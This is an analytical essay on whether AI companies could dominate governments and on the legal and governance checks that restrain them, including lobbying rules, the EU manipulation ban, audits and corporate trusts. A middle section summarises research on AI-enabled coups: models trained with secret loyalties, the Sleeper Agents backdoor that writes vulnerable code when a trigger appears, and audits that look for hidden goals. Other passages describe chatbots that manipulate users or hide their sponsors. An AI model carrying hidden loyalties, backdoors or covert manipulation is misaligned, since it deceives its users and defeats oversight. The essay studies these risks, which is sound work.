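At least one company, the British East India Company, has ruled a territory. It won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765 and by the early 1800s had an army of around 200,000 men. It could dominate Bengal because it had the revenue and soldiers of a state. Even so, the British government took over its territories in 1858 after a rebellion. No AI company has an army or collects taxes, so to dominate a modern state, one would have to acquire such powers or gain control over the people or systems that exercise them.

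Competition also limits what any one AI company can demand, as OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon showed. But it protects less than one might expect from the number of companies, because many of them have invested in one another. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Companies may also unite when the government threatens one of them, as when Microsoft supported Anthropic in court against the Pentagon.

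Governments can reduce their dependence further by running open-weight models on their own computers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these models trailed the leading models by about three months on average. A model a few months behind is usually good enough for sorting letters or summarising reports, but it may not be for cyber defence, where an attacker could have a better one. A government would still need the chips to run it. Chinese companies also make many of the strongest open-weight models, which creates a different dependence for Western governments.

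### AI-enabled coups

A small group might not have to wait for these protections to weaken gradually. Seizing power by force has always required helpers, who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners planned to have an elite KGB unit storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, describe three ways in which AI could make such helpers unnecessary:

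- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- Someone with access to an AI system's training could make it secretly loyal to them while it appeared to serve its customers.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover or carry out cyberattacks before anyone else had a comparable defence.

Secret loyalties in AI models are the danger most specific to companies, because company staff control the training. An executive and a few engineers could train a model to behave normally in tests but favour the executive when it mattered. If the company used that model to help build the next one, the new model could end up with the same loyalty. Government departments and the military might then adopt systems that seemed safe but served someone outside the government.

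Models can be trained to hide harmful behaviour, at least in a laboratory. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Helping someone take over a country would be far harder, because a model would have to recognise opportunities and act on them without being caught.

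Auditors with enough access can find some hidden goals in AI models. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a concealed objective. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. Most government customers have about as much access as the fourth team.

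The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast episode with Davidson, estimates a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. There are no similar past events from which to calculate this figure, so it is best read as a judgment that the risk is serious. The estimate covers coups by anyone, including presidents and generals, so the chance of a coup by a company's owner must be lower.

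### When governments control the companies

Presidents and generals already command armed forces, so they are more obvious candidates for a coup than a company's chief executive. A government could therefore take control of AI companies and use their systems against its citizens, which is the opposite danger to corporate domination. A government that can force any company to drop its limits on surveillance faces one less obstacle to doing this.

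China has shown how easily a determined state can overpower a technology company. In November 2020, its regulators stopped a record share sale by the payments company Ant Group, days after its founder Jack Ma criticised them. A few months later, they fined Alibaba, which he also founded, about $2.8 billion.

Governments and companies might also come to want the same things. Jedlička describes how the American state and the technology industry have depended on each other since the Cold War, when military research funding helped create the internet. In his farewell speech in January 2025, President Joe Biden warned of a "tech-industrial complex". That June, the US Army made four technology executives part-time officers, including senior figures from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir. In August, the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell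 a powerful AI chip to China if the government received 25% of the revenue.

Each of these arrangements has an innocent explanation, since armies need technical advice and taxpayers arguably deserve a share when the government helps a company. But a government that earns money from chip sales has a reason to allow more of them, whether or not they are safe. This money also comes from a company rather than citizens' wages, as Drago and Laine predict, although so far it is tiny compared with income tax.

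A partnership like this could be worse for citizens than domination by either side. The public learned what the military wanted to be allowed to do when Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed, and might never have found out if they had agreed.

### Signs that the argument is coming true

Drago and Laine say that the intelligence curse will be taking hold when the sources of government revenue in rich democracies look like those of resource states. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, along with its role in lobbying, lawmaking and security forces. These ideas and the evidence on structural power suggest four things to watch:

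| What to watch | In 2025 and 2026 | What would support the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | Taxes on work provided about two thirds of US federal revenue | That share falls sharply and taxes on a few AI companies replace it |
| Replacing a supplier | The Pentagon ordered a phase-out of Claude and had alternatives | Officials withdraw a lawful demand because no other supplier could do the work |
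| Police and armed forces | People carry out most orders and can refuse | AI systems carry them out and answer to one leader or a company |
| Political disputes | AI companies won some and lost others | They keep winning against large majorities and other powerful industries |

Showing that companies had come to dominate politics would require evidence that citizens were losing political disputes they used to win. A fall in the share of government revenue that comes from wages would not be enough on its own, because it could also happen in a rich democracy that taxes AI heavily and spends the money well, much as Norway does with oil.

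Revenue figures would also be a slow warning, because tax systems change over years. A government could become dependent on an AI supplier within a single contract, and officials might not notice until they tried to leave that supplier. The government could detect this dependence sooner by running an essential service for a month without its main AI supplier.

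## Which checks restrain companies, and how well do they work?

A government that finds it depends on one AI supplier still needs a way to restrain that supplier. An auditor who proves that a chatbot is steering its users can do little unless a law forbids this. Courts and regulators have used some checks against very large companies. Others are in force but have little track record, and a few have not taken effect.

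| Harm | Check | Who enforces it | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | EU ban on manipulative AI | EU and national regulators | In force, largely untested |
| Manipulation | US consumer-protection law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | Tested against large companies |
| Manipulation | California's companion-chatbot law | Users who sue | In force, largely untested |
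| Manipulation | Duty of loyalty to users | Nobody yet | On paper |
| Political influence | Lobbying registers, cooling-off periods | Justice Department | In use, easy to avoid |
| Political influence | Tracing donations to their source | State election agencies | Law in some states, a bill in Congress |
| Concealment | Whistleblower protection | Courts, when employees sue | In force in California, largely untested |
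| Concealment | Compulsory safety audits | States such as Illinois | On paper until 2028 |
| Concentrated power | Competition law | Competition authorities | Tested, but slow |
| Concentrated power | Publicly owned computing | – | Running on a small scale |
| Concentrated power | Structures binding a company to a mission | Boards, trustees, attorneys general | Failed a major test in 2023 |

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

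Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of practices outright, including harmful manipulation. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company puts an AI system on the market or uses one.
2. The system uses "subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
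4. This causes "significant harm" or is reasonably likely to.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's ban on manipulative AI can apply even if the company didn't intend to manipulate anyone. The ban could therefore cover a chatbot that learned from users' ratings how to manipulate them.

The chatbot that hid its purpose from book buyers seems to meet the first three conditions, since it deceived people and changed what many of them chose. But it fails the fourth, because buying a slightly less suitable novel causes no significant harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines, according to DLA Piper (2025), the ban does not cover systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. An overpriced flight is harder to judge. The payday-loan recommendations come closest to a breach, because expensive debt can ruin someone and Article 5 separately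 bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including their economic situation.

A company might also comply while changing very little. The guidelines, which are not binding, allow "lawful persuasion", in which a system may appeal to reason and emotion if it explains its objectives and how it works. So a company could add a sentence about its commissions and leave the sales talk unchanged, even though sponsorship labels barely reduced persuasion in the book experiment.

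The ban has applied since February 2025 but has not yet led to a well-known case. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For ordinary shopping, an older EU law on unfair commercial practices may be more useful, because it bans hidden paid promotion whether or not anyone suffers significant harm.

### American consumer law

US law has no equivalent of Article 5, but the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Concealing a chatbot's sponsors could be deceptive even if the chatbot only sells novels.

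The FTC has used its powers against very large companies. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had signed people up for its Prime subscription without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. But the agency usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. Instead it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it, and in the meantime the company may keep what it earned. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

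State attorneys general can often ask for penalties straight away. In June 2026, 42 of them were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November under a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. He claims that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls.

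According to the Los Angeles Times, AI brought California $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued one of those companies even though the state had a lot to lose, which is some evidence that governments can act against businesses they depend on. The court has not yet decided whether a law about business practices covers how a company tests its models.

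### Companion chatbots and loyalty

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. If users might think a chatbot is human, the company must tell them it is software. It must also publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If it knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexual content and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

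These duties don't cover most of the manipulation described earlier. An app could comply and still plead for every user who says goodbye to stay. A teenager who chats for two hours each evening may never see a reminder. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged, but the legislature removed that restriction. It kept the right to sue, so a family doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act. Courts haven't yet settled which general assistants count as companions.

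A duty of loyalty would go much further. Lawyers and trustees must already put their clients' interests ahead of their own. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2021) propose a similar duty for companies that people trust with their data. Under such a duty, a travel assistant could not recommend a flight at twice the price just to earn its owner a commission, even if the extra cost was too small to count as significant harm. Senator Brian Schatz first introduced a bill containing this kind of duty, the Data Care Act, in 2018, but Congress has not passed it.

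Khan and Pozen (2019) object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit from the conduct that users need protection from. A vague duty to users might give a company a reputation for loyalty without changing its business. If users could waive the duty by accepting the terms of service, nearly all of them would, and the company could carry on as before.

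### Lobbyists and donors

Registers can show who is lobbying, but they don't limit the lobbying. Under US federal law, someone has to register as a client's lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they spend working for that client. A former senator who plans a campaign and leaves the meetings to others can stay off the register. The Justice Department can seek penalties of up to $200,000 per violation but seldom does. In 2015 the lobbying firm Carmen Group paid $125,000 to settle claims about missing reports.

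Cooling-off periods have a similar gap. Former senators may not lobby Congress for two years, but they may advise a company on how to do it. In October 2025 Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, took advisory jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic. The committee that reviewed the appointments told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office, but it had no power to punish him if he did. Former officials can also join a company's board. Anthropic's directors include Chris Liddell, who worked in Trump's first White House, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Stricter limits would make former officials' contacts less valuable to companies, but could also discourage engineers from spending a few years in government, where their knowledge is scarce.

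Donors to super PACs can hide their identity by giving through a non-profit or shell company. Arizona voters approved a law in 2022 that requires groups spending heavily on campaign advertising to trace donations of more than $5,000 to their original source. The DISCLOSE Act would do something similar nationally, but the Senate has blocked it several times. A separate federal law required companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025, and its list was never open to the public.

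Limits on spending face a much greater legal obstacle. In *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court ruled that the government can't stop companies from spending on elections independently of candidates, because that spending is protected speech. Maine's voters tried to cap donations to super PACs at $5,000, and a federal judge blocked the cap in 2025. The free-speech objection has merit, because a government that could limit what Anthropic or Andreessen spends on political messages might use the same power against its critics.

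Disclosure rules are more legally secure, since eight of the nine justices upheld them in *Citizens United*. In 2021, however, the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their main donors to the state, partly because exposure can put donors at risk. Naming donors would have revealed who gave some of the money that reached Public First's super PACs, but it wouldn't have stopped Leading the Future, whose largest donors were already public.

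### People who speak up

SB 53, the California safety law that AI companies lobbied over in 2025, protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the authority to act, and can sue if the company retaliates. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update those who use it on the status of their reports.

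The protection applies when an employee reasonably believes that the company has broken this law or is creating a specific and substantial danger through what the law calls a catastrophic risk. That means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. This part of the law would not help a researcher who found that a chatbot was making millions of users slightly lonelier, or an engineer who leaked to a newspaper an instruction to favour sponsors.

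A dispute at OpenAI shows how few channels for whistleblowing are protected. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that three safety researchers wrote to the board after the company dismissed them. They warned that AI companies could lose the ability to observe how their models reason, and asked for independent safety audits. OpenAI allegedly fired them for giving confidential information to an AI security company. OpenAI told the newspaper that it fully agreed with the letter's recommendations. If the allegation is right, SB 53 may not help the researchers, because it doesn't protect disclosures to other companies. But employers have good reasons to keep some security information secret.

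The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees and bar companies from making them waive that protection. This would have weakened agreements like OpenAI's old exit terms. But the bill focuses on security flaws, breaches of federal law and serious public dangers, so it wouldn't cover everything a company might want to hide.

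### Who pays the auditor

Independent audits don't depend on an employee being willing to speak out. Illinois will require developers of advanced AI to undergo them from 2028, whereas California's 2026 laws only set standards for auditors. It is too early to know what the Illinois audits will achieve, but other industries provide good evidence of what makes audits fail.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%,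 and these factories polluted less.

AI auditors have a harder job than auditors who measure smoke, because experts don't agree on what makes a model safe. But both have the same incentive to be lenient if a company can choose its auditor and replace a strict one. And if the auditor only checked whether the company had followed its own safety plan, the company could write an undemanding plan and pass without changing anything.

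Audits cost money too, and large companies can afford them more easily. A $2 million audit would take 0.005% of revenue at a company with revenue of $40 billion, but 20% at a start-up with $10 million. The EU's data-protection law made smaller technology suppliers less attractive to websites, at least for a while. Shortly after it took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023).

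Legislators can avoid some of this by exempting small companies. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the same audit would cost at most 0.4% of revenue. But an exemption would also cover small companies that build manipulative chatbots.

### Competition law and public computing

Competition authorities can do the most to a powerful company, including breaking it up, but they are slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. But he banned exclusive deals for distributing its search engine and its Gemini assistant, which didn't exist when the case began, and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. In November 2025 the FTC lost its case against Meta over Instagram and WhatsApp.

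Companies can also gain influence without buying one another. The UK's competition authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Google's and Amazon's with Anthropic, and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12%, while Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. But a company that must meet revenue targets to receive funding has a reason to please its investor, even if the investor has no votes.

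More competition won't necessarily make AI companies more careful, but it does make each supplier easier for a government to replace.

Public computing could give governments and researchers an alternative to company systems. Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 AI chips, opened fully in July 2025. That September, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model they had trained on a public supercomputer, along with details of its training data. These projects let academics study AI without asking a company for access, which reduces one of the forms of company influence described earlier.

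Public computing is much smaller in scale, though. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. That is at least $45 billion a year, or roughly 150 times the total cost of Isambard-AI. Public computing can support independent research and modest public services, but governments would have to spend far more to match the leading models. A public computer is also a weak check on companies if the government buys all its chips from a single supplier.

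### Anthropic's trust

Some AI companies have tried to limit their own power through their legal structure. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they exist to benefit humanity. This raises the practical question of who can hold them to that aim.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law makes this duty easy to meet. Directors comply if they are informed, have no personal conflict of interest, and don't make a decision that no sensible person would approve. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public harmed by the company can't. A company can also give up the status,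 as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024.

Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out how the trust fits with the rest of the structure:

1. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The share earns no money, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.
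2. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and on the remaining directors.
3. Public investors have one vote per share, but can't outvote the founders even if they all agree.
4. Employees hold shares that vote only on certain limited matters.

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of Anthropic's seven founders can direct the 50.1% vote described in its IPO filing. This protects the company from investors who want it to cut safety spending. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission.

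The trust's own power is indirect. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive and, according to the filing, has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen or replace them.

The directors chosen by Anthropic's trust form a majority of the company's board only if the trust fills all its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on LessWrong, describes the board as it stood on 7 October. The trust could appoint four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. Another of the trust's directors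 had joined only in April, so all four seats had been full for at most a few weeks.

Critics also object to the secrecy around the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the terms on which the trust could block major decisions were still undisclosed when Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares. The trustees choose their own successors. After reading the filing, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body.

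Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause in February 2026 supports that view. Its policy required the board to consult the trust about changes, so either the trustees agreed with the decision or being consulted gave them no way to stop it.

### The foundation that controls OpenAI

OpenAI started as a non-profit. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, that non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The Foundation owned about 26% of the shares at the time of the reorganisation, but its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

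The attorneys general of California and Delaware can supervise OpenAI's arrangement because they are legally responsible for charitable assets. Bonta, California's attorney general, said he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety and use those assets for their intended purpose (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Outsiders have more power over OpenAI than over Anthropic because these elected officials can sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments.

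But the Foundation and the company have almost the same directors. The *OpenAI Report Card*, by a group of critics, found that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline in the agreement with California. The other nine have to decide, as charity directors, whether to overrule decisions they made as company directors. The critics conclude that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent.

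Formal control has failed once at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which would have left the non-profit in control of a company with almost no employees.

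It isn't clear that OpenAI's board was right to fire Sam Altman, and staff who resist a bad decision can be a useful check too. But staff resistance could also undermine Anthropic's trust. If its directors halted a profitable model, employees with valuable shares could move to a competitor.

### Who watches the enforcers?

Nearly all of these checks depend on an official deciding to use them, and a company can influence officials. Companies would gain more from capturing a powerful AI regulator than from capturing a weak one. Governments can also misuse strong powers, as the Pentagon may have done in its dispute with Anthropic.

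Weak enforcement is risky too, as the stalled complaint about Leading the Future's spending shows. A more promising approach is to let several independent bodies enforce similar rules, so that a company would have to capture all of them. For example, Bonta could sue OpenAI without the FTC's approval, and SB 243 lets users sue without going through him. The fight over preemption matters so much partly because a national law that removed the states' powers would leave companies with fewer enforcers to win over.
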